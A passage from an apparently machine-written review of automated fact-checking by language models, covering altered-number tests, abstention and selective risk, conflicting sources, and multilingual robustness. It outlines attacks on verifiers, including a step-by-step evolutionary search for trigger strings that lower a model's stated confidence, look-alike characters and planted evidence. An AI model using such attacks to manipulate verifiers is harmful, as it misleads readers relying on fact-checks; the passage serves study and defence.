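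Filling the gap is still a fault, because a verifier should notice that the claim is incomplete. GPT-5.4 Pro also seems to have filled the gap. It answered "false" to 17% of claims with hidden numbers and to 22% of unaltered true claims, so hiding the number did not make it more doubtful. Hiding numbers is of little use as an attack, though, because a claim without a number would mislead few readers about that number.

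The small model's perfect score is not good evidence of careful checking either. Every training claim that contained "####" was labelled "false", so the model could reject these claims from the symbols alone. When Aarnes and Setty trained a version on every type of change except hidden numbers, it rejected only 13% of claims with hidden numbers. A version trained only on hidden numbers and unaltered claims rejected every claim with hidden numbers, but only 18% of claims with wrong numbers written as words.

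Minus signs have a similar problem. "Quarterly earnings was −5%" contradicts evidence of 5%, but models often treated the minus sign as a stray hyphen, which it could be in a typed claim. None of the six changes produces a true claim with a negative number, so a model that had learned to reject every claim with a minus sign would pass this test but also reject a correct report of negative economic growth.

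Altered numbers were harder for GPT-5.4 Pro to judge than ordinary false claims. It rejected 95% of ordinary false claims and scored 2 to 9 points lower on the other four changes. Those scores are still higher than its 78% on unaltered true claims, but that comparison is less fair because the 78% measures how often the model correctly answered "true", while the other scores measure how often it correctly answered "false".

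The model leans towards "false". It rejects 22% of true claims and accepts only 5% of false ones, perhaps partly because "false" is the only way to express doubt when the evidence is thin. This lean raises its scores on altered claims, because it would have rejected some of them anyway. But the lean can't explain most of the result. GPT-5.4 Pro answered "false" to 18% of ranges that contained the right figure and 93% of those that didn't, so the numbers clearly affected its verdicts.

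The attack success rate accounts for the lean because it counts only claims that the verifier first judged correctly. The published scores don't give this rate directly, but they set a rough upper limit. If every wrong answer came from a claim the model had originally accepted, the rate would be 14 ÷ 78, or 18%, for numbers written as words, and about 8% for ranges. The true rates are probably lower.

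These figures are very close to GPT-5's in the 2025 test, which were 86% on words, 92% on ranges and 20% on hidden numbers. If the remaining errors were mainly due to limited ability, a newer and stronger model should have made fewer. Ambiguous labels and the lack of a third answer probably account for a good share of them.

### How far the training carries over

Aarnes and Setty left one change out of training at a time and report that the gains extend to changes the model hasn't seen. The table combines their results for the three changes that have both a true and a false version. The last three columns average the two scores.

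| Change left out | False version rejected | True version accepted | Average | Average, untuned | Average, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 98% | 54% | 76% | 83% | 92% |
| Digits to words | 62% | 93% | 78% | 79% | 94% |
| Range | 95% | 66% | 81% | 84% | 94% |

A model that had not seen approximations in training rejected nearly all the false ones, but it also rejected almost half of the true ones. On average, the models did no better on a change they hadn't seen in training than Qwen3 did before any tuning. This comparison somewhat overstates the untuned model's performance, because its scores leave out the 10% to 18% of answers that didn't follow the required format. Even so, the claim that the gains generalise holds only for the false versions, and only for some changes.

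Another argument that the model actually compares numbers is that training helped most when the altered number was close to the original. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points when the two differed by up to 10%, but by 2.9 points when they differed by more than 100%. The authors argue that a model that only detected signs of editing would improve evenly or gain most on the obvious changes. However, close numbers also left the most room for improvement. Training removed about 62% of the errors on them and 88% of the errors on the most distant numbers, which is evidence against this argument. The analysis also excludes hidden numbers, since they have no distance to measure.

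The tuned model's results on other datasets were mixed. On a Spanish dataset, it rejected 97% of the claims that an edit had made false and the untuned model rejected 74%, but the untuned model's score is based only on the 175 of 717 claims for which it gave a readable answer. On AVeriTeC, a set of English claims, the two were about equally accurate when both gave a verdict, but only the tuned model always gave one.

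The clearest failure came when the evidence changed instead of the claim. The VitaminC dataset pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. The test used 5,227 pairs in which a changed number reversed the correct verdict.

| Qwen3 8B | Single verdicts correct | Both verdicts in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 91% | 84% |
| Trained on altered claims | 78% | 54% |
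| Trained on altered evidence | 98% | 97% |
| Trained on both | 98% | 97% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at this. For example, it labeled "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". It checked whether the two numbers were close instead of whether the first exceeded the second. A prompt describing this mistake raised its pair score only to 69%. Part of the loss may come from the missing reasoning, because the untuned model wrote several hundred tokens before its verdict, while the tuned model answered immediately.

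The training labels may have contributed to the mistake. In one published example, "over 30 million filed" was changed to "over 10–15 million filed" and the result was labeled false. The new claim is still literally true, since anything over 30 million is also over 15 million. A model trained on such labels may learn to ignore the word "over".

Training on both kinds of change solved the problem without a trade-off. The combined model also scored 98% on QuanTemp, compared with 81% for the model trained only on altered evidence. A developer can therefore get both skills from one small model, but has to anticipate both kinds of error.

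### Records, rankings and time-bound claims

All of these tests change a figure that the verifier can usually find in the evidence, but many real claims depend on figures that the claim doesn't mention. One example in Aarnes and Setty's paper is the claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020, "matching the lowest rate in five decades". A sentence giving the rate for that month confirms the 3.5%, but checking the comparison takes about 600 monthly figures.

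If x_t is the value in year *t*, the claim that it is the highest since year *s* means that

x_t > x_u for every year u between s and t, and x_s ≥ x_t

Suppose a rate was 6% in 2018, 4% in 2019, 3% in 2020 and 5% in 2021. The claim that the 2021 rate of 5% was the highest since 2010 is false because the 2018 rate was higher, even though the 5% figure is correct and is the highest since 2018. One higher value refutes such a claim, but supporting it requires the complete series. Rankings have the same problem. A country is third only if exactly two others are ahead of it, so a search that misses one of them gives the wrong rank.

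A verifier also needs to know when someone made a claim and use the figures for that time. "Unemployment is at a 50-year low" was right in February 2020 and wrong by April, after the pandemic had closed much of the economy. Accuracy on the six number changes is weak evidence of how well a verifier handles any of this, and the 2026 paper itself warns that robustness to date arithmetic, unit conversions and numbers in tables is not guaranteed.

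### Rates and denominators

A number can also match the evidence exactly and still describe the wrong group. One QuanTemp claim was that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would "see avg tax increase of $794". The evidence gives both figures, but the $794 is the average for the 8 million households whose taxes would rise, out of nearly 122 million in the bottom three-fifths by income. If taxes stayed the same for all the others, the average increase would be

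$794 × 8 ÷ 122 ≈ $52

The claim is false because it uses the wrong denominator. In V and colleagues' test, a verifier that used the claim itself as its search query labelled it "conflicting". A verifier that first broke the claim into questions, including whether the plan raised taxes on average, correctly labelled it false.

Breaking claims into questions helped most with comparisons. The table gives macro-F1 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on QuanTemp's four types of claim. An automatic classifier assigned the types, and people who checked a sample agreed with it about 80% of the time.

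| Type | Share of claims | Example | Search with the claim | Search with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 47% | Ohio's unemployment is over 10% if it includes people who have stopped looking for work | 50% | 53% |
| Temporal | 27% | A 1974 comedy film inspired the title of an Aerosmith song | 60% | 61% |
| Interval | 15% | The average homeowner in Austin pays $1,300 to $1,400 towards schools elsewhere | 49% | 56% |
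| Comparison | 11% | One body recorded 20 times more vaccine reactions than another | 41% | 54% |

Checking a comparison requires two quantities, often from different pages, so a search for the whole claim can easily miss one. Many temporal claims, like the Aerosmith example, contain a date but require no reasoning about time, which may be why temporal claims look easiest here.

### Competition results since 2024

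QuanTemp became the basis of an annual competition. In 2025, ten teams entered the English contest. According to the *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025), only one beat the best system from the original QuanTemp paper, and its lead was not statistically significant. The winner used a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write questions and a fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to reach the verdict.

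The 2026 contest set a different task, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026). Entrants received several chains of reasoning that a language model had written about each claim, ranked them by how well they led to the correct verdict, and then gave their own verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 59% in English with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's F1 was only 13% on "conflicting" claims, which implies an average of about 82% on true and false ones, so the conflicting claims account for much of the low overall score.

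Splitting claims lowered this system's score to 56%, although breaking them into questions had helped a 2024 system. That system used the questions to find evidence, whereas Sinha and Shrestha trained their model on the separate parts and gave each part the verdict of the whole claim. If half of a false claim is true, this trains the model to label a true statement false.

Poor evidence could also be lowering scores. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) criticise earlier datasets for relying on loosely supervised web searches. Their successor to QuanTemp supplies relevant evidence for each claim.

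### Choosing the years and the data

The hardest of these tests gives the verifier raw data instead of text. In *TSVer*, Strong and Vlachos (2025) matched 304 real claims to 400 sets of yearly figures from the website Our World in Data. The verifier has to choose the relevant sets, countries and years, then give one of four verdicts, including one for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

The choice of years can determine the verdict. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, made a claim about the country's emissions and economic growth. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1990 with 2019 and judged the claim supported. The annotators, following a published fact-check, used figures up to 2020 and disagreed, because the pandemic had changed the figures. Neither end year is neutral, since stopping at 2019 leaves out the latest year and 2020 was too unusual to reveal much about the long-term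 trend.

The choice of data matters as much. Our World in Data has separate figures for a country's yearly, per-person and cumulative emissions. If a country's emissions grow more slowly than its population, its yearly total rises while its emissions per person fall, and a politician can truthfully cite either trend.

| Model | Accuracy | Overlap with annotators' data and years |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 28% |
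| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 26% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 62% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 3% |

About 54% of the claims are refuted, so a verifier that always answered "refuted" would come within 10 points of the best model. With 280 test claims, the differences between the top three models could easily be due to chance.

The last column multiplies two scores. One is the F1 score for choosing the right data sets, and the other is the overlap in years:

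overlap = (years chosen by both) ÷ (years chosen by either)

The low values show that models usually picked different data or years from the annotators, but the measure can miss an error that changes the verdict. In the Johnson example, 1990–2019 and 1990–2020 overlap by 97% (30 of 31 years) but led to different verdicts.

The system pasted figures into the prompt as tables, which also limited the results. A data set contains about 11,000 records on average, and Llama 3.1 8B selected so much data that it did not fit in the prompt for 42.5% of claims. An agent that could write a short program to filter the figures and find the maximum would avoid that problem, though it would still have to decide which years made a fair comparison. Such agents were common by late 2026.

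## Missing or conflicting evidence, and when to abstain

A verifier should abstain, declining to call a claim true or false, when a search finds nothing useful or good sources still disagree. It can fail by giving a verdict that the evidence doesn't justify, or by abstaining when the evidence is good enough to support one.

### Four kinds of unsettled claim

The evidence may have nothing to do with the claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave verifiers the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, along with eight passages written for other claims. One passage mentioned React 365, a prank website that has only the number in common with the claim.

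Evidence can also cover only part of a claim. Another claim in the same test names two men who threw bacon at a mosque and says a court jailed them for eight months. The evidence describes the attack and the sentence but doesn't name the men.

Sources can contradict each other. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had quit, but a BBC page contradicted the report.

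Finally, a claim can be too vague for any evidence to settle. "Crime is out of control" gives no place, period or type of crime, and people disagree about what counts as "out of control".

A further search might find the two men's names, and information about the two news outlets could help a verifier choose between them. Neither would help with a vague claim, because only the speaker can clarify it.

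### How FEVER and AVeriTeC label them

FEVER has a single verdict for claims that its evidence can't settle. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, added a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence.

| Situation | FEVER | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant evidence | not enough evidence | not enough evidence |
| Partial evidence | not enough evidence | usually not enough evidence |
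| Contradictory sources | no separate verdict | conflicting evidence |
| Vague claim | no separate verdict | no separate verdict |

Deciding whether partial evidence is enough to support a claim takes judgment. AVeriTeC's annotators labelled the bacon claim "supported", presumably because the details of the attack and the court's sentence were enough to identify the case.

The fourth verdict covers both disagreement between sources and cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2020 claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions "in previous years". The annotators found that emissions fell 12% between 2007 and 2017, from 7,371 million tonnes to 6,472 million, but also that carbon dioxide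 emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures don't contradict each other. The verdict depends on which years the speaker meant, and someone who compared 2007 with 2018 could reasonably call the claim supported.

In AVeriTeC, one annotator first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, which deals with most vague claims before anyone judges them. Another writes questions about the claim, finds answers on the web and chooses a verdict. A third then sees only the questions and answers and chooses again. If the two verdicts differ, a new pair of annotators repeats the work, and if the verdicts still differ, the claim is dropped. Depending on the part of the dataset, 20% to 28% of claims needed this second round. The process makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some claims on which careful people disagree, and a verifier in use would still face those.

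FEVER's "not enough evidence" claims are a weak test because they come without gold evidence. If researchers pair them with random sentences, a verifier can get them right just by noticing that the sentences are off topic. Learning to notice this helped little in FEVER's full pipeline or on multi-hop claims with a missing article. AVeriTeC is a better test because its annotators also collected questions and answers for claims that the evidence didn't settle.

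### Coverage and selective risk

Accuracy treats a false verdict and an unnecessary abstention as equally bad. Two other measures separate them:

coverage = (claims the verifier calls supported, refuted or conflicting) ÷ (all claims)

selective risk = (wrong verdicts among those claims) ÷ (those claims)

Only a "not enough evidence" verdict counts as abstention here. A "conflicting evidence" verdict counts as an answer because it is a definite claim about the evidence.

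Pavlíček and colleagues' results show why both measures matter. They tested verifiers on 300 AVeriTeC claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. For each claim, the verifiers received the annotators' evidence mixed with passages on related topics from other claims, and could not search for more. The verifiers were open models from 2026, compressed to 4 bits per weight and run without written reasoning, so they are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

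| Verifier | Right, of 300 | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 68% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 71% | 23% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 49% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 53% | 24% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 26% | 28% |

The smaller Qwen model got 62% of claims right, compared with 52% for the larger one. But it also gave more wrong verdicts, 50 out of 203 compared with 28 out of 146, so a newsroom that published every verdict would print almost twice as many errors with the smaller model.

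Which model is better depends on what an error costs. Suppose that passing an undecided claim to a human fact-checker costs 1 unit and publishing a wrong verdict costs *c* units. Counting a few failed replies as undecided, the total costs are

smaller model: 97 + 50c

larger model: 154 + 28c

The larger model is the better choice once *c* is more than about 2.6. A wrong fact-check can damage someone's reputation, so many organisations would probably set *c* well above that. A researcher who will sort thousands of posts by hand afterwards might set it below 2.6.

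The difference between a 25% and a 19% selective risk could be due to chance with samples of this size. The larger model's caution may also come partly from the prompt, which the researchers had developed using the smaller one. Nemotron answered the fewest claims but was wrong on the largest share of those it answered, so frequent abstention doesn't guarantee a low risk.

### Results on the two rare verdicts

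The main evidence on real claims comes from competitions based on AVeriTeC. An entry gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and it has found evidence close enough to the annotators'. In 2024, the best of 21 entries, built on GPT-4o, scored 63%. The best score in 2025 was 33% (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The two scores aren't comparable, because the 2025 contest allowed only open models that could run on one modest graphics card at a minute or less per claim, and graded the evidence differently.

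These totals are a poor measure of how verifiers handle unsettled claims. Of the 1,000 claims in the 2025 test set, 719 were refuted, 222 were supported, 42 had not enough evidence and 17 had conflicting evidence. A verifier that never used the last two verdicts could still be right on 94% of claims, so teams had little to gain by working on them.

Scores on the two rare verdicts are very low. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the 2025 contest scored above 0.1 on either. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) covers a later contest on claims that combine text and images, and reports scores close to zero on both verdicts for every entry. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), by one of the leading teams, reports F1 scores near zero on conflicting evidence for all the team's prototypes. The team also trained a separate model to recognise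 only that class, but this failed too. They blamed the shortage of examples, since fewer than 7% of the training claims have the label.

The test with fixed evidence suggests that the two verdicts are hard for different reasons. The table shows how many claims of each kind the verifiers got right.

| Verifier | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | Not enough evidence (45) | Conflicting (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
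| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

When given the evidence, the models recognised most of the claims that didn't have enough. The near-zero competition scores on this class may therefore come largely from the search and from the rule about evidence, because it's hard to define what a system should find for a claim that the evidence can't settle. But the models used the verdict far too often. The 27B Qwen model answered "not enough evidence" 151 times and was right only 38 times. The researchers had also left out the annotators' unanswered questions, so the packets for some claims in this class may have contained little besides passages on other subjects, which would make those claims easier to recognise.

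The models still almost always failed to identify conflicting evidence. A shortage of training examples can't fully explain this, because these models were prompted and had not been trained on AVeriTeC's labels. To give this verdict, a model has to accept evidence for both sides without settling on the stronger one, and for cherry-picking it also has to work out what the speaker left out. The verdict is also loosely defined, as the claim about US emissions shows, and people seeing only the evidence for the first time might not agree on many of these claims.

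### Choosing between sources that clash

When sources contradict each other but one of them is unreliable, as in the Pogba case, a verifier should give a verdict rather than abstain. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* presents CONFACT, a dataset that tests whether models can do this. Every claim in CONFACT is either true or false, so it doesn't test when a model should use AVeriTeC's fourth verdict.

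The researchers began with 3,180 claims on which fact-checkers had reached a clear verdict. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers collected the top ten Google results for each question. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, but human annotators confirmed a conflict for only 287 of them. Agreement among the annotators was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so deciding whether two pages conflict is itself difficult.

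The table shows accuracy, then macro-F1, on those 287 claims. The source descriptions summarise each outlet's record using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70%, 64% | 78%, 68% | 76%, 68% |
| Direct answer, with source descriptions | 73%, 66% | 78%, 68% | 78%, 70% |
| Chain of thought | 76%, 66% | 72%, 64% | 74%, 68% |
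| Chain of thought, with source descriptions | 78%, 66% | 72%, 68% | 77%, 72% |
| One answer per passage, then a majority vote | 83%, 49% | 83%, 49% | 83%, 49% |

Of the 287 claims, 236 are false, so always answering "no" would be right 82% of the time. Majority voting did little more than answer "no", as its low macro-F1 shows. The other prompts distinguished true from false claims to some extent, but none was as accurate as always answering "no".

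Describing the sources to the model raised macro-F1 by 0.3 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and prompt. Removing pages from unreliable outlets before the model read anything did not bring the same improvement, perhaps because it also removed the misleading reports that the model had to recognise. GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the open models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest current ones may do better.

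Four language-technology researchers also found the task hard. They judged 20 of the claims and got about half right, with or without source descriptions. They often answered "unsure", which was always counted as wrong because the answer key contained only yes and no. Their lower accuracy therefore shows only that they were more willing to abstain than the models, not that they were worse at judging evidence.

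A test with a single correct answer can count a reasonable reading of the evidence as wrong. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a chatbot that was asked for India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article used to write the question put it at 7%, but the chatbot found an industry website that put it at 10% to 12% and answered 10%. The researchers counted this as an error. The best reply would have given both published figures, since they were so far apart.

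### Verdicts without evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their test with all the annotators' evidence removed to measure unwarranted verdicts directly. Only passages written for other claims remained, so a verifier should nearly always have abstained. The 9B Qwen model still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model did so on 21.

Most of these verdicts matched AVeriTeC's label, 27 of 43 for the smaller model and 17 of 21 for the larger one. A passage about another claim may sometimes have contained useful evidence, or the models may have remembered the facts. A right answer from memory is still a fault in a verifier that is supposed to rely on its evidence, because a user can't check it.

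The researchers also tested a system that requires a quotation before it gives a verdict. Two prompts propose quotations for or against a claim, software confirms that each quotation exists, and a third prompt, the auditor, judges what it establishes without being told which side proposed it. If no quotation survives, the system abstains. With the 9B model in every role and the real evidence removed, this system still gave 38 verdicts, barely fewer than the plain verifier. One was on the vegan claim. Both proposers quoted the passage about React 365, which was genuine but concerned a different statement. The auditor accepted that the claim came from "a prank website", and the system returned "refuted".

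With the real evidence restored, the same system abstained too often. It abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the plain 9B verifier had judged correctly. For example, it abstained on the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy. The evidence gave three figures between 8% and 11%, and the auditor in one version of the system judged that they refuted the claim. A rule in the software then blocked that finding because the figures were for particular years and the claim didn't specify a year.

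### Unnecessary retreats

The bacon claim shows how a verifier can be too literal. The 9B model called it supported and treated the missing names as a minor gap. The 27B and Gemma models answered "not enough evidence" because no passage named the men. Their answer follows the prompt, which required evidence for the whole claim, but the annotators' standard was less strict.

This strictness affects true claims most, because any detail missing from the evidence gives a strict verifier a reason not to call a claim supported. The 27B model got about as many refuted claims right as the 9B model (73 versus 74) but far fewer supported ones (44 versus 72). It answered "not enough evidence" on 59 of the 105 supported claims.

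An attacker can exploit the same tendency, for example with the look-alike characters that pushed models towards "not enough evidence" in FACTEVAL. The attack success rate hides this, since it counts every lost verdict alike. For claims whose correct verdict is "supported" or "refuted", and leaving aside the "conflicting" verdict, it can be divided into two parts:

attack success rate = reversal rate + retreat rate

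Suppose a verifier judges 80 of these claims correctly and a rewording makes it fail on 16. If 4 verdicts flip between "supported" and "refuted" and 12 become "not enough evidence", the attack success rate is 20%, with a 5% reversal rate and a 15% retreat rate. A system that passes abstentions to human staff can tolerate a high retreat rate, although an attacker could then overload the staff. A fully automatic system would stop correcting those claims.

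Any such test needs a baseline, because verdicts also change for trivial reasons. When the 9B model was given the same evidence five times in different orders, its verdict stayed the same for only 200 of the 300 claims.

It's not clear whether larger models generally abstain more, so size alone is a poor guide to how cautious a verifier will be. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering study that found the opposite: large models tended to give wrong answers when the text was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made errors even when it was sufficient. Their own results cover four models and one prompt.

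### Confidence under attack

Instead of leaving the decision to the model, a developer can ask it to state its confidence and publish only verdicts above a threshold. If *p* is the chance that a verdict is right, publishing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, compared with 1 for passing it to a person. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if

p > 1 − 1/c

If a wrong verdict costs ten times as much as a human check, the fact-checker should give a verdict only when its confidence is above 90%, and otherwise refer the claim to a person. This rule works only if the stated confidence matches the real chance of being right and nobody can manipulate it.

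Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could lower a model's stated confidence without changing what a question means. One group of attacks removes each word of a question in turn to see how much the confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms or misspells them. Another builds a trigger that works on many questions:

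1. The program makes random strings from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty.
2. It adds each string to the model's instructions and measures how far the average confidence falls on a sample of questions.
3. It keeps the most effective strings, joins parts of them together and swaps some of the words.
4. It repeats the process for several generations and keeps the best string.

These attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%. They also changed many answers, and in the worst setting they changed every answer that had been correct. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

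The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, all at least two years old by late 2026. The questions were about medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning, and the models received no evidence to judge. Most outsiders also lack the access needed to change the developer's instructions, although attacks on the question itself don't require it.

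The method is still relevant to verifiers because it needs only the confidence that the model writes in its answer. If a verifier prints "85% confident" next to its verdict, an attacker can use that number to guide a search, as the probabilities did in the search against Jev. Keeping the score internal and showing users only the verdict or an abstention would reveal less.

The attacks also aimed only to lower confidence, which would push correct verdicts below the threshold and reduce coverage. Someone spreading a false claim might prefer to raise confidence in a wrong verdict, and the success of these attacks doesn't show that doing so is as easy.

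### Chatbots and breaking news

Chatbots have become less likely to abstain. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the rate at which they declined to answer fell to zero, according to The Decoder. The rise in errors could come partly from questions that the chatbots would previously have declined. Error rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, so a chatbot can answer every question without having a high error rate.

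Claims about breaking news are a natural test of how chatbots handle missing evidence, because nobody has checked them yet. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before and again after it published its own articles on them. It tested three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 of them made before its article appeared. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real. All three gave the correct answer once the article was out. Other errors persisted, and two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had misattributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly added that he was not the mayor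 of New York.

These results don't give an error rate, because Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions. They are also weak evidence about written claims, since 27 of the 33 early errors concerned pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, and that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT. Google made a similar complaint about the interface, called the Gemini models out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the chatbot may have had better evidence to find by then. But if a model couldn't see a picture, it should have abstained, and in these cases the models gave definite answers.

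Full Fact has since started a benchmark, and its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), covers text. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. These were ordinary questions rather than attacks, and they ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The chatbots had to find the evidence themselves or rely on their training.

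Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. The recurring errors were mostly failures to recognise what a question left open. Some chatbots gave old figures or policies as current. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. When a question doesn't name the country, a good reply would ask which one the user means or give the rule for each.

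## Claims and evidence in other languages

Nearly all the results so far concern claims in English, apart from a small test of number-checking in Spanish. Verifiers tend to do worse in languages with less text online. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and found significant weaknesses in the less common ones.

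Such a gap has four possible causes. The model may misread the claim, or read it correctly but make poor use of evidence in that language. There may be less evidence to find. Or the fact-checkers whose verdicts serve as the answer key may apply different standards in different countries. To separate these causes, a test has to change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to vary |
|---|---|
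| Misreading the claim | The language of the claim |
| Poor use of evidence | The language of the evidence |
| Less evidence to find | Whether the verifier searches or receives gold evidence |
| Different standards | The organisation that set the verdict |

Few studies do this.

### English, German, Greek and Romanian

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two small open models from 2024 on 190 claims in each of four languages. The claims came from EuroVerdict, a collection of European fact-checks. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checker's own article, after GPT-4o-mini removed any sentences that gave away the verdict. GPT-4o-mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English for a second test. The table shows accuracy with the evidence otherwise unaltered.

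| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 51% | 43% |

Llama's results fit the list of languages it officially supports, which includes German but not Greek or Romanian. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) gives the full list.

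Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways, each at two strengths (40% or 70% of the affected sentences). The first deleted random sentences, the second deleted the sentences closest in meaning to the claim, and the third swapped in unrelated sentences. The fourth changed details in the sentences closest to the claim. It did the most harm, reducing Llama's accuracy in English from 80% to 22% at the lower strength and 17% at the higher one. In German, it reduced accuracy from 71% to 31% and 24%, whereas swapping in unrelated sentences at the lower strength reduced it only to 67%.

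### What those scores measure

Shah writes that only refuted claims counted towards accuracy, and that only the verdict "refuted" counted as right. Under that rule, a verifier that always answered "refuted" would score 100% in every language, and the test has no supported claims that would expose it. Llama's scores of 80% in English and 18% in Romanian may therefore partly reflect how readily it answered "refuted" in each language. Picking one of the four verdicts at random would give 25%. Llama may have answered "not enough evidence" when it struggled with Romanian, but the published scores don't separate those answers from verdicts of "supported".

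The rule also doesn't match the reported scores. Llama's German score of 70.53% is 134 out of 190, but only 109 of the German claims are refuted, so at least 25 of the verdicts counted as right must be for other claims. If the scores are ordinary accuracy over all 190 claims, always answering "refuted" would score 95% in English and 90% in Romanian, well above either model.

The claims also differ between languages, so the gap between English and Romanian could partly reflect harder claims or less clearly written articles. The comparison before and after translation is more reliable because it uses the same claims. Llama's count rose from 34 to 96 out of 190, which is good evidence that language was a large part of the problem. But Shah doesn't say whether the articles were translated too. If only the claims were translated, Llama must have been able to use many of the Romanian articles,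 and its main difficulty was reading the claim. If both were translated, we can't separate the first two causes using this result.

The results with altered evidence are even harder to interpret. Suppose an article says that Peter Yates directed *Bullitt*, and an edit changes the name to Phillip D'Antoni. The claim that D'Antoni directed the film is still false, but the evidence now supports it. A verifier that follows its evidence should change its verdict, and this test would count that as an error. The fall from 80% to 17% shows that Llama depends heavily on the evidence. This dependence is dangerous if someone has planted the evidence, as in the English tests of contaminated collections, but the fall doesn't show that Llama misread anything.

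Two other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, graded Llama's explanations. DeepSeek's average grade for the English explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 under the heaviest edits. Shah suggests that such grades underestimate the damage, but the judges were grading how well Llama used the evidence it had, so the grades should fall only a little if Llama was mostly following the altered text. The grades for logic and use of evidence fell more than the others, so some of Llama's reasoning probably also got worse.

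Shah also concludes that losses grow in languages with fewer resources. But Llama's losses from the edited details shrank in percentage points, from 63 in English to 46 in German, and it could have lost at most 18 in Romanian.

A better version of this test would relabel each claim after its evidence changed and include true claims. *M4FC* (2025), a multilingual dataset of claims about images, is a partial example. In one setting, it replaces about half of the false claims with true ones written for the purpose, so a verifier can't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

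### The same claims in eleven languages

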